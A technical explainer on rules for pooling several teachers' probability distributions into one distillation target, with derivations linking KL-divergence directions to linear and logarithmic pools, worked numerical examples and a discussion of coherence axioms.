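# How to combine several teachers' or overseers' probability distributions into one training target

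## What does it mean to pool several teachers into one training target?

A machine-learning model, the *student*, can learn from the judgments of a *teacher* as well as from raw data. The teacher may be a larger model, a person who labels examples, or an *overseer*, which is a person or model whose judgments determine which outputs earn reward or approval in training. For each input, the teacher supplies a probability distribution over the possible answers, and training moves the student's own distribution toward it. The distribution the student is trained to match is called the *target*.

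Developers often have several teachers that disagree, but the student can give only one distribution per input. So the developer needs a *pooling rule*, a function that turns several distributions over the same outcomes into one.

Statisticians and philosophers call this problem opinion pooling. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine three climate experts who put the probability of a certain amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A plain average gives 0.5, but one could also use a weighted average that counts the most competent expert more, or a geometric average. Dietrich and List argue that the appropriate rule depends on what the pooled opinion is for and whether the experts share their information.

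Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combine two reported probabilities, 0.3 and 0.8, for a yes/no question. Averaging gives 0.55, the geometric rule 0.57 and multiplication 0.63. All three exceed one half, so anyone who checks only the yes/no answer will miss the difference, but a student trained to match the probability will learn a different value under each rule.

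### Where the distributions come from

The teachers are often an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained ten speech-recognition networks with the same architecture and procedure, varying only the random starting values. This variation alone made the networks differ enough that their averaged predictions were clearly better than those of the individual networks. Disagreement among such teachers comes more from randomness in training than from differences in what they have learned.

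Human annotators usually give one label each, so their distribution comes from counting labels. If seven annotators out of ten choose A, then A gets 0.7. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a study of how to train on such counts, points out that they encode ambiguity in the task, whereas a teacher model's probabilities encode the model's confidence. The pooling formulas treat a 0.7 the same way whether it means that seven in ten people chose A or that one model is 70% sure of A.

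Specialist models are a newer source of teachers. A laboratory trains one model for mathematics, another for coding and so on, then merges them into a single general student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used more than ten such teachers for one student, with a weight for each specialist in the training loss. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds related schemes in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, and notes that all of them require deciding which teacher is relevant and how much weight to give it. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own outputs and the teachers score each token (a word or piece of a word).

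Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, create one teacher per data supplier by fine-tuning a copy of a base model on that supplier's dataset. They assume that the datasets will share the skill the buyer wants but have different flaws, including deliberate poisoning. Disagreement between teachers is a warning sign here, so the pooling rule has to suppress whatever only one teacher has learned.

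Panels of model judges also produce distributions. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), each judge assigns a probability to every allowed score for an answer. The method then weights each judge by its estimated reliability on that example, pools the distributions with a weighted geometric mean and computes one expected score. The full distributions held much of the useful signal, which is lost if a panel keeps only each judge's most probable score.

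### What training does with a target

The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*. If the target gives outcome x the probability t(x) and the student gives it q(x), the loss is

−Σ t(x) log q(x), summed over all outcomes.

A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each outcome and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit. At the usual softmax temperature of 1, it is q(x) − t(x), the student's probability minus the target's. If a student starts at one third on each of three outcomes and the target is (0.405, 0.405, 0.19), the gradient is about −0.07 on the first two outcomes and +0.14 on the last, so a training step raises the first two logits and lowers the last. The gradient is zero on every logit only when the student's probabilities equal the target's.

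The student is therefore trained to express whatever uncertainty the pooling rule puts into the target. If the target puts half its probability on "I don't know", a student that matches it and samples its answers will decline about half the time. In practice the match is inexact, and Hinton and colleagues note that a small model typically cannot reproduce its targets perfectly.

A *soft label* is a target that spreads probability over several answers, while a hard label names only one. The small probabilities in a soft label carry information that a hard label lacks. In an example from the same paper, an image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The student can learn something from this ratio about how similar the classes are, and a pooling rule can preserve or distort such ratios.

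Cross-entropy is closely related to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

Wang and Yoon (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, write the cross-entropy as this divergence plus the teacher's entropy. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so minimising the cross-entropy gives the same student as minimising the divergence.

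KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters a good deal in training. *Forward KL*, KL(teacher || student), penalises the student for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher. *Reverse KL*, KL(student || teacher), penalises the student for giving high probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives three answers probabilities of (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) and the student gives them (0.80, 0.01, 0.19). Forward KL is 1.22 in natural-log units, because the student gives almost no probability to the second answer, while reverse KL is only 0.51. Swapping the two distributions swaps these values. People call reverse KL mode-seeking because it puts a relatively small penalty on a student that concentrates on one of the teacher's most likely answers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*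 (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes reverse KL as the standard loss for on-policy distillation. With several teachers, the choice of direction can itself determine the pooling rule.

### The pooling rules

Let n teachers give outcome x the probabilities p₁(x), …, pₙ(x). Any weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative and sum to one. For each rule, Z is the constant that makes the pooled probabilities sum to one over all outcomes.

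The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities:

t(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x).

A weighted average of the teachers' distributions needs no rescaling to sum to one. Sampling from it is the same as picking a teacher at random, according to the weights, and then sampling from that teacher. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and the weights are the probabilities of those alternatives. The alternatives might be two readings of an ambiguous question.

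The *logarithmic pool* is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled:

t(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z.

If a teacher with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, however strongly the other teachers favour that outcome. If this happens for every outcome, the pooled values are all zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one, so Dietrich and List define the rule only for teachers who give every outcome a positive probability.

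The *multiplicative pool* drops the weights:

t(x) = p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x) / Z.

Multiplying the n teachers' distributions and rescaling is the same as taking their equally weighted logarithmic pool, raising its probabilities to the nth power and rescaling again, which sharpens every preference in the pool. For a yes/no question, this multiplies the teachers' odds. According to Tammet and colleagues, that is correct if each report is a calibrated probability, all the reports start from the same prior, and the teachers' evidence is independent given the true answer. The prior must also be even, since otherwise the product counts it more than once. The more general version in Dietrich and List corrects for this by also multiplying by a fixed distribution. The plain product is also called a *product of experts*, after Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999), but some recent papers use that name for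 the geometric mean, which behaves quite differently when teachers agree.

The *pointwise minimum* keeps, for each outcome, the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

t(x) = min(p₁(x), …, pₙ(x)) / Z.

Here Z is the *overlap*, the amount of probability that all the teachers share. Narang and colleagues use this rule to generate training text for their student, because a high probability from only one teacher cannot raise a token's minimum.

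Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, place the equally weighted versions of several of these rules on one scale. Their power mean averages the r-th powers of the teachers' probabilities, takes the r-th root and rescales. Setting r = 1 gives the linear pool, the limit as r approaches 0 gives the logarithmic pool, and as r falls toward minus infinity the result approaches the pointwise minimum. They interpret r as a degree of optimism, because a high r follows the teacher that gives an outcome the highest probability and a low r follows the one that gives it the lowest. The multiplicative pool is not on this scale, since a product of probabilities is not an average.

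The *pointwise median* takes the middle of the teachers' probabilities for each outcome and rescales. With two teachers it coincides with the plain average, so it becomes a separate rule only from three upward. *Majority vote* reduces each teacher to its single most probable outcome and puts the whole target on the outcome with the most votes:

t(x) = 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else.

Keeping the vote shares instead of the winner gives a soft label, the linear pool of the individual votes.

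*Routing* does not combine anything. A function d picks one teacher for each input, and the target is that teacher's distribution:

t(x) = p_d(x), where d depends on the input.

Lin and colleagues describe the common form, in which mathematics questions go to the mathematics teacher and coding questions go to the coding teacher.

### A worked example

The table uses an example question with three possible responses, A, B and "I don't know". Teacher 1 assigns them probabilities (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) and teacher 2 assigns (0.01, 0.80, 0.19), so each is fairly confident in an answer that the other nearly rules out. The middle column shows the result of applying each rule to these two distributions with equal weights. The last column shows the result when both teachers report teacher 1's distribution.

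| Rule | Teachers disagree | Teachers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) | (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) |
| Logarithmic pool | (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) | (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) |
| Multiplicative pool | (0.15, 0.15, 0.69) | (0.95, 0.0001, 0.05) |
| Pointwise minimum | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) |
| Pointwise median | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) | (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) |
| Majority vote | tie between A and B | (1, 0, 0) |
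| Routing | either teacher's own distribution | (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) |

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for each response, then divides by the sum of those means. The mean for "I don't know" is 0.19, since both teachers gave it 0.19. The mean for each of the other two responses is about 0.089, since one teacher gave it 0.80 and the other gave it 0.01. The three means sum to 0.369, so "I don't know" ends up with 0.52, more than either teacher gave it, because it is the only response that neither teacher rated very low. Multiplying the probabilities or taking their minimum favors it even more. The minimums are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.19, an overlap of 0.21, and "I don't know" makes up nine tenths of that.

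With a third teacher, the median and the average can differ. If that teacher gives (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), the medians are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.19, which become about (0.38, 0.38, 0.24) when rescaled to sum to 1.

When the teachers agree, most of the rules return the distribution they share. Majority vote discards their uncertainty, and the multiplicative pool raises A from 0.80 to 0.95. Whether this increase is a mistake depends on the teachers' evidence. Dietrich and List discuss experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9. If the experts have studied the same information, the pooled probability should also be 0.9. If each has separate private evidence, it should be higher, because the group knows more than any member. For two such experts with an even prior, multiplication gives about 0.99.

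That contrast concerns *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated source gives 0.9, nine in ten occur. If two calibrated experts have the same evidence and both give 0.9, the event still occurs nine times in ten, so a student trained on 0.99 would be overconfident. If their evidence is independent, a student trained on 0.9 would be too cautious.

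*Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else. The example treats it as one more outcome with its own probability. But the argument for multiplying concerns rival hypotheses about the world, and "I don't know" is a response to the question, so the 0.69 that multiplication gives it is a result of the arithmetic and doesn't measure anyone's ignorance. A developer may still want a student that declines when its teachers disagree.

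Pooled probabilities have *coherence* if they stay consistent with one another when outcomes are merged or split, or when the probabilities are updated on evidence. When A and B are merged into "some answer", both teachers give it 0.81. The logarithmic pool of these merged reports also gives 0.81, but pooling the three original outcomes first and then merging A and B gives 0.48. The linear pool gives 0.81 in either order, though it fails other consistency tests.

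### How the two traditions met

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. Stone's "opinion pool" was for a group whose members must decide together, agree on how much each result is worth and differ only over the probabilities. Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) reviews the field, classifies the proposed solutions and includes an annotated bibliography.

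Hinton, working in machine learning, wanted to model complicated data such as images of faces, and objected that averaging distributions always makes them vaguer. Multiplying them instead lets each expert enforce one constraint. In a model of sentences, one expert might ensure that the tenses agree and another that singular and plural forms agree. Hinton trained his experts together, and observed that research on logarithmic pools had concentrated on finding weights for experts that had already learned separately.

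Distillation turned the pool into a training target. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had shown that a single small model can acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea in 2015. Their ensemble of ten speech networks classified 61.1% of short audio frames correctly, against 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way, and one student distilled from the ten reached 60.8%. They allowed the target to be "an arithmetic or geometric mean" of the ensemble's predictions but said little about the difference. *AVSD* (2026), which presents a method in which a model learns from several views of its own predictions, derives both means from the two directions of KL divergence and connects them to the classical opinion pools.

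## Which pooling rule does a training loss apply?

A developer can train a student on several teachers without computing a pooled target, usually by minimizing a weighted sum of losses, one per teacher. If the losses are KL divergences, minimizing this sum already pools the teachers, and the direction of the divergence determines the pooling rule. Forward KL gives the linear pool, and reverse KL gives the logarithmic pool.

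### Forward KL gives the linear pool

Take a single prediction. The teachers' distributions are p₁, …, pₙ, their weights w₁, …, wₙ sum to one, and the student's distribution is q. Writing out the weighted sum of forward divergences and collecting the terms that contain q gives

Σₖ wₖ KL(pₖ || q) = Σₖ wₖ Σₓ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x) − Σₓ [Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)] log q(x).

The first part involves only the teachers. The square bracket in the second part is the linear pool, L(x), so the second part is the cross-entropy between the linear pool and the student. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the target's entropy, and therefore

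Σₖ wₖ KL(pₖ || q) = KL(L || q) + C.

The constant C is the entropy of the linear pool minus the average entropy of the teachers. It is zero when the teachers agree, grows as their distributions differ more, and does not depend on the student.

### Reverse KL gives the logarithmic pool

With the student in the first position, the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities get averaged instead of the probabilities themselves:

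Σₖ wₖ KL(q || pₖ) = Σₓ q(x) log q(x) − Σₓ q(x) Σₖ wₖ log pₖ(x).

A weighted average of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. Let Z be the sum of these geometric means over all outcomes and G(x) the logarithmic pool, so that each geometric mean equals Z·G(x). Substituting this gives

Σₖ wₖ KL(q || pₖ) = KL(q || G) − log Z.

Z is at most one, so −log Z is never negative. Like C, it measures the teachers' disagreement and does not depend on the student. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) credits Abbas (2009) with the result that the logarithmic pool minimises this sum. The identity is a little stronger than that result because it holds for every q, not only at the minimum.

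This matters for small students because the sum of divergences ranks a student's possible outputs exactly as the single divergence to the pool does, even if the student lacks the capacity to match either pool.

For the two teachers from the earlier example, (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) and (0.01, 0.80, 0.19) over A, B and "I don't know", with equal weights, C is 0.508 and −log Z is 0.997, in natural-log units (nats). The table gives the weighted sums for four possible students.

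| Student's distribution | Sum of forward KLs | Sum of reverse KLs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (one third each) | 0.559 | 1.064 |
| Linear pool (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) | 0.508 | 1.223 |
| Logarithmic pool (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) | 0.734 | 0.997 |
| Teacher 1's own distribution | 1.731 | 1.731 |

In each column, the loss is lowest at its own pool, where it equals the constant. Copying one teacher is the worst of the four choices under both losses. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because of how a limited student approximates a single target with several peaks, so the term doesn't imply that a sum of reverse divergences makes the student pick one teacher.

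With the same teachers, weights and starting point, the choice of direction can reverse the first training step. If the student starts uniform, training on the forward sum raises A and B and lowers "I don't know", as in the earlier gradient example. Training on the reverse sum lowers A and B and raises "I don't know", because the gradient on each logit is q(x)[log(q(x)/G(x)) − KL(q || G)], or about (+0.08, +0.08, −0.17) for A, B and "I don't know" respectively.

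Reverse KL is common in on-policy distillation, including in DeepSeek-V4. Many systems with weighted specialist teachers therefore use a logarithmic pool, whether or not their developers describe it that way. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the weights at every token and holds them constant during the update, which keeps the identity valid. If one teacher has a weight of one, the loss reduces to routing.

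The identities have two limits. If a teacher gives an outcome zero probability, the reverse sum is infinite for any student that gives that outcome a positive probability. When a student generates its own text, each token affects the context for later predictions, so −log Z is constant at each token but not over the whole text.

### Other divergences give other means

The two directions of KL belong to a larger family, the *alpha-divergences*:

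D_α(q || p) = [1 − Σₓ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(q || p), and as α approaches 0 it becomes KL(p || q). Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that the distribution minimising the weighted sum Σₖ wₖ D_α(q || pₖ) is a generalised mean of the teachers:

t(x) = [Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)^τ]^(1/τ) / Z, with τ = 1 − α.

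Their proof uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero shows that q(x)^(α−1) × Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)^(1−α) must have the same value for every outcome x. Solving for q(x) gives the generalised mean, and strict convexity rules out any other minimum. The exponent τ equals r in the power mean of Razafindralambo and colleagues, so the theorem gives a training loss for each value of r.

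| τ | Pooling rule | Divergence from each teacher | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Pointwise minimum | largest value of log(q/p) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | chi-squared, Σ(q − p)²/p | (0.09, 0.09, 0.83) |
| 0 | Logarithmic pool | KL(q \|\| p) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) |
| 1 | Linear pool | KL(p \|\| q) | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | chi-squared, Σ(p − q)²/q | (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) |
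| +∞ | Pointwise maximum | largest value of log(p/q) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.11) |

At the two infinite ends, the pool minimises the divergence from the worst-matched teacher instead of a weighted sum of the divergences. For the pointwise minimum, the loss is the largest ratio between the student's probability for an outcome and the lowest probability any teacher gives it. Because the student's probabilities must sum to one, the loss is smallest when that ratio is the same for every outcome, which makes the student's distribution the rescaled minimums.

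When τ is zero or below, the combined distribution excludes any outcome that at least one teacher gives zero probability, but when τ is above zero, it excludes an outcome only if every teacher does.

The theorem concerns the best student, but a short calculation extends it to every student. Substituting the generalised mean back into the sum gives

Σₖ wₖ D_α(q || pₖ) = Z^τ D_α(q || t) + a constant.

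So a limited student also trains toward t on any one input. The factor Z^τ is 1 for both KL divergences, but it varies from input to input for other members of the family. For the harmonic mean it is 1/Z, which is 4.4 in the example and 1 where the teachers agree. A student trained with that loss therefore puts more of its limited capacity into inputs where its teachers disagree. Computing the harmonic pool first and then training on it would not have this effect.

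The table doesn't include the multiplicative pool, and scaling up the weights doesn't produce it. Giving each of n teachers a weight of 1 instead of 1/n multiplies the reverse-KL loss by n but leaves its minimum at the logarithmic pool. To train toward the multiplicative pool, a developer has to add (n − 1) times the student's entropy to the loss with weights of 1. This term penalises uncertainty, which makes the multiplicative pool sharper than the logarithmic one.

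Chan and colleagues also point out that the expected accuracy of answers sampled from the linear pool is the weighted average of the teachers' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the best teacher. For example, if two equally weighted teachers are right 60% and 80% of the time, answers sampled from their pool are right 70% of the time. By the forward-KL identity, the same limit applies to a student that matches the forward sum exactly and samples its answers. It does not apply to a student that always gives its most probable answer, since averaging can rank the correct answer first more often than any teacher does.

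The rules with τ at zero or below have no such ceiling. Chan and colleagues used them to combine pairs of models, or pairs of prompts to one model, on five tasks that included database queries, school mathematics and word sorting. They generally beat the better member of the pair, except on multiple-choice questions, and the pointwise minimum did best overall. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the pools generated answers directly, without training a student.

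### Does training on the mixture converge faster?

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, compare the KL divergence from the pooled target to the student, KL(L || q), with the weighted sum of the divergences from each teacher to the student. KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so by Jensen's inequality the pooled loss is never larger than the sum. They conclude that training on this mixture is easier, and recommend it both for "faster convergence due to the Jensen lower bound" and because it avoids giving the student conflicting targets.

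The inequality is right for the linear pool, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two losses differ by C, which is the same for every student. In the example, C is 0.508 for both an untrained student and a finished one. Subtracting a constant does not change a gradient, so with the same weights, temperatures, data order and optimiser, both losses take the student through the same steps, apart from rounding. The mixture's loss curve is lower by C and has the same slope.

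The conflict between teachers is also the same under both losses. For a uniform student, teacher 1 contributes a gradient of −0.47 on A and teacher 2 contributes +0.32. Their average, −0.07, is the gradient the pooled target gives directly. Flouro and Chadwick's paper is theoretical and has no training runs to compare with this result.

The two losses differ in some variants. Some developers soften the student's distribution with a different temperature for each teacher, so no single q appears in all the terms. Others save computation by drawing one teacher at random for each example. This keeps the average gradient the same but makes individual gradients noisier, so a precomputed mixture could well speed up training.

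Flouro and Chadwick state the inequality for any pooling rule that satisfies their five axioms, which they say include geometric means among the rules allowed. Their proof covers only the linear pool, and the inequality fails for the logarithmic pool. Suppose the student in the running example has the distribution (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Its average forward divergence from the teachers is 0.90, but its forward divergence from the logarithmic pool is 1.68, because that pool assigns more than half the probability to "I don't know" and the student assigns it almost none.

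Their safety result has the same gap. They argue that if the teachers give an unsafe output different probabilities, its pooled probability must be lower than the highest of them. This is true of the linear pool, but not always of the logarithmic pool. If the third response in the example is unsafe and the teachers' distributions are (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) and (0.01, 0.84, 0.15), the linear pool gives that response 0.17. The logarithmic pool gives it 0.48, far more than either teacher does, as happened with "I don't know". A developer who trains with reverse KL therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

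### Pooling beliefs about parameters

*Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ordinary multi-teacher loss, which adds the cross-entropy on the true labels to λ times the weighted sum of cross-entropies with the teachers. According to the paper's theorem, minimising this loss is equivalent to logarithmic pooling. This at first seems to conflict with the forward-KL identity, which gives linear pooling for the same teacher terms.

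Both results are correct, because they pool different things. Fang and colleagues treat the student's parameters as unknown quantities and express each teacher's influence as a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings. A setting gets a higher prior density if it makes the student's outputs resemble the teacher's. For a single prediction, teacher k's prior is proportional to

Πₓ q(x)^(λpₖ(x)),

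which is a Dirichlet density, a standard distribution over probability vectors, with its peak at q = pₖ. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of these densities. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the pooled density is proportional to

Πₓ q(x)^(λ[w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)]).

The term in square brackets is again the linear pool of the teachers' answers, and the density peaks where the student's output equals that pool. Taking a geometric mean of beliefs about which student is best therefore leads to an arithmetic mean of the answer probabilities. So although this paper describes ordinary distillation as logarithmic pooling, a single teacher cannot veto an answer in the training target.

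Fang and colleagues propose averaging the priors instead of multiplying them. If the teachers disagree and λ is large, the averaged prior has a separate peak near each teacher, and the labelled data can favour one peak over another. They illustrate this with two bell curves centred on 2 and 6 and data with a mean of 3.5. Their method keeps two peaks, while the ordinary loss returns one value between them.

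The gradient of the logarithm of an averaged prior is a linear pool of the teachers, with each teacher weighted in proportion to its original weight times the density its prior gives to the student's current output. A teacher therefore counts for more on inputs where the student already resembles it. Because the labels also shape the student, they help determine which teacher counts most, so the method falls between averaging the teachers and routing each input to one of them.

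Fang and colleagues also set the original weights separately for each example, giving more weight to teachers whose distributions have lower entropy. Unless confident teachers tend to be right, this favors overconfidence rather than expertise.

In the first simulation, two teachers specialised in different regions of a yes/no classification problem and were right 66% and 67% of the time overall. A student trained with the ordinary loss reached 72%, with or without the entropy weights. The mixture prior raised this to 79% with equal weights and 83% with entropy weights, and reduced the mean squared error of the student's probabilities from 0.08 to 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. The mixture prior helped much less in a second simulation, which had five classes and three teachers. It reached 85% with equal weights and 87% with entropy weights, compared with 85% for the ordinary loss, and did better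 on some classes and worse on others. On one class that none of the teachers had specialised in, the mixture prior scored 76% or 82%, depending on the weights, against 84% or 85% for the ordinary loss.

These comparisons change more than the pooling rule. The new method draws many samples of the student's parameters by adding noise to the training updates, while the ordinary loss yields a single setting. A baseline that combined ordinary distillation with a Bayesian neural network, which also represents uncertainty about parameters, reached 77% in the first simulation with equal weights, so some of the gain there may come from the Bayesian treatment. The new method's uncertainty estimates look more robust. Its intervals came close to their nominal coverage in both simulations, while the competing methods missed by up to ten percentage points in the second. On real protein data, the student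 was also more uncertain about proteins found in several parts of the cell, which its training set had excluded.

### Matching the pool to a score

The identities describe what a loss does but give no reason to prefer one pool over the other. Neyman and Roughgarden offer one based on how the final forecast will be judged. A *scoring rule* awards points to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if reporting honest probabilities maximizes the forecaster's expected points. If p(j) is the probability given to the outcome j that occurred, the logarithmic score is ln p(j) and the quadratic score is 2p(j) − Σₓ p(x)².

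For any proper score, let S(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. Neyman and Roughgarden take the gradient of S at each expert's forecast, average the gradients using the experts' weights, and look for the forecast whose gradient equals that average. For the quadratic score, the gradient is 2p, so the method averages the probabilities and gives the linear pool. For the logarithmic score, the gradient is ln p + 1, so it averages their logarithms and gives the logarithmic pool.

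The pool matched to a score provably has the best guaranteed advantage over the experts. This advantage is the profit of an agent who receives the score of the forecast it submits and pays each expert a weighted share of that expert's own score. The matched pool is the only forecast that maximises the agent's worst-case profit. If every outcome has positive probability, the profit from submitting it is also the same whichever outcome occurs.

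The running example can illustrate this if we read "I don't know" as "neither A nor B", since we can only score outcomes that can turn out to be true. The logarithmic pool beats the teachers' average log score by 0.997 nats whichever outcome occurs, which is the constant −log Z from the reverse-KL identity. The linear pool beats that average by 1.51 nats if the answer is A or B, and by nothing if it is neither. Under the quadratic score, the linear pool is the one with a constant gain, 0.312 points in all three cases.

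The logarithmic pool guarantees a better worst case in this example, but the linear pool has the higher expected gain in log score unless the probability of "neither" is above about 0.34. Both teachers put that probability at 0.19. A developer who trusts their estimate would prefer the linear pool, while the logarithmic pool makes more sense for someone who doesn't know which outcomes to expect.

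Ordinary distillation with cross-entropy, the negative of the log score, produces the linear pool. The loss is the same, on average, as drawing a teacher at random, drawing an answer from that teacher and scoring the student on it. Answers drawn this way follow the linear pool, so the student gets its best expected score by reporting the linear pool under every proper score. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error therefore changes how heavily training penalises different mistakes, but not the pool. Neyman and Roughgarden match the log score to the logarithmic pool because their problem is different. In theirs, the outcome comes from the world, its probability is unknown, and the pool has to do well against the teachers' own scores.

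*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* recommends choosing a pooling rule according to which differences in probability matter. A later version gives an example in which one weather model gives a hurricane a 0.1% chance and a less informed model gives it 20%. The linear pool, which is the plain average, is about 10%, and the logarithmic pool is about 1.6%. If the difference between 0.1% and 1% would change the preparations, the paper recommends the logarithmic score and its pool, partly because a calibrated model needs good evidence to report so low a number. The argument depends on that calibration, because a model that reports 0.1% out of overconfidence lowers the logarithmic pool just as much. For a campaign consultant looking for close races, the difference between 0.1% and 1% hardly matters, and the paper considers the linear pool reasonable.

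Matching the pool to the score also makes the weights easier to choose. If the score meets a technical condition, as the quadratic and logarithmic scores both do, the matching pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so a search over weights can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Neyman and Roughgarden show that adjusting the weights by a gradient step after each outcome gives a total score whose shortfall from that of the best fixed weights in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. This bound requires a score with a limited range, so it covers the quadratic score with the linear pool but not the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. The method also requires known outcomes, so a developer who uses it to learn teacher weights needs some inputs with trustworthy answers.

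## Which rules keep the pooled probabilities coherent?

Every pooling rule returns probabilities that sum to one over a single list of outcomes. But developers train a student on many related questions, and the pooled answers can be incoherent even when every teacher's answers are coherent. Statisticians and philosophers have expressed coherence as formal conditions, or axioms, and worked out which rules satisfy each one, but no rule satisfies them all.

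### Unanimity

The mildest condition in Dietrich and List is that when all the teachers report the same distribution, the pool should match it. The linear and logarithmic pools satisfy this condition because their weights sum to one, and a weighted mean of identical numbers is that number. The multiplicative pool violates it, as when it turned two reports of 0.80 into 0.95.

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) also state a stricter version, in which the pool must keep any single probability on which the teachers agree, even if they disagree about everything else. In their example, two people both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. The linear pool leaves "no rain" at 0.5, but the logarithmic pool raises it to about 0.515, just as it raised "I don't know" in the running example.

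### Merging and splitting outcomes

Dietrich and List call a rule *eventwise independent* if the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the teachers give that event. (This is unrelated to statistical independence between events.) They cite a proof by McConway (1981) that a rule meets this condition exactly when merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.

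The table gives the pooled probability of "I don't know" for the two teachers of the running example, (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) and (0.01, 0.80, 0.19), under four ways of listing the outcomes. The last two columns split "I don't know" into two wordings. If the teachers have the same wording habits, each gives 0.095 to each wording. If they have opposite habits, one gives the two wordings (0.18, 0.01) and the other gives them (0.01, 0.18).

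| Rule | A and B merged into "answer" | A and B separate | Two wordings, same habits | Two wordings, opposite habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Pointwise minimum | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Only the linear pool is always unaffected by splitting an outcome into parts. Under the logarithmic pool, splitting an outcome lowers its total share unless all the teachers split it in the same proportions, because otherwise the geometric means of the parts add up to less than the geometric mean of the whole. The multiplicative pool lowers the share even when the teachers split the outcome identically. If two teachers each split a probability of 0.19 into equal halves, the two products of 0.095 × 0.095 add up to only half of 0.19 × 0.19.

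This matters in practice because the list of outcomes is often arbitrary. One dataset has a single label for dogs, while another has one for every breed. A language model's vocabulary may contain "Yes" and "yes" as different tokens, so two teachers that give the same answer but capitalise it differently count as disagreeing. Training on a sum of reverse KLs, which amounts to logarithmic pooling, then moves probability away from their shared answer. A developer who uses any rule in the table except the linear pool should decide which outcomes count as the same answer and merge them before pooling.

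Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that this stability is special to averaging. In Dietrich and List's statement of the theorem, if there are at least three outcomes and the rule accepts every possible combination of distributions, then the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity. A short argument shows why. Let D be the function that turns the teachers' probabilities for an event into the pooled one, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for every event. If the teachers give A the probabilities a₁, …, aₙ and B the probabilities b₁, …, bₙ, they give "A or B" the sums. Pooled probabilities must add up too, so

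D(a₁ + b₁, …, aₙ + bₙ) = D(a₁, …, aₙ) + D(b₁, …, bₙ).

Weighted sums are the only functions with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy this equation for all such a and b, and unanimity makes the weights sum to one. With only two outcomes, the equation requires only that the pooled "yes" and "no" probabilities sum to one. The logarithmic pool also meets this requirement, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer averaging for an isolated yes/no question.

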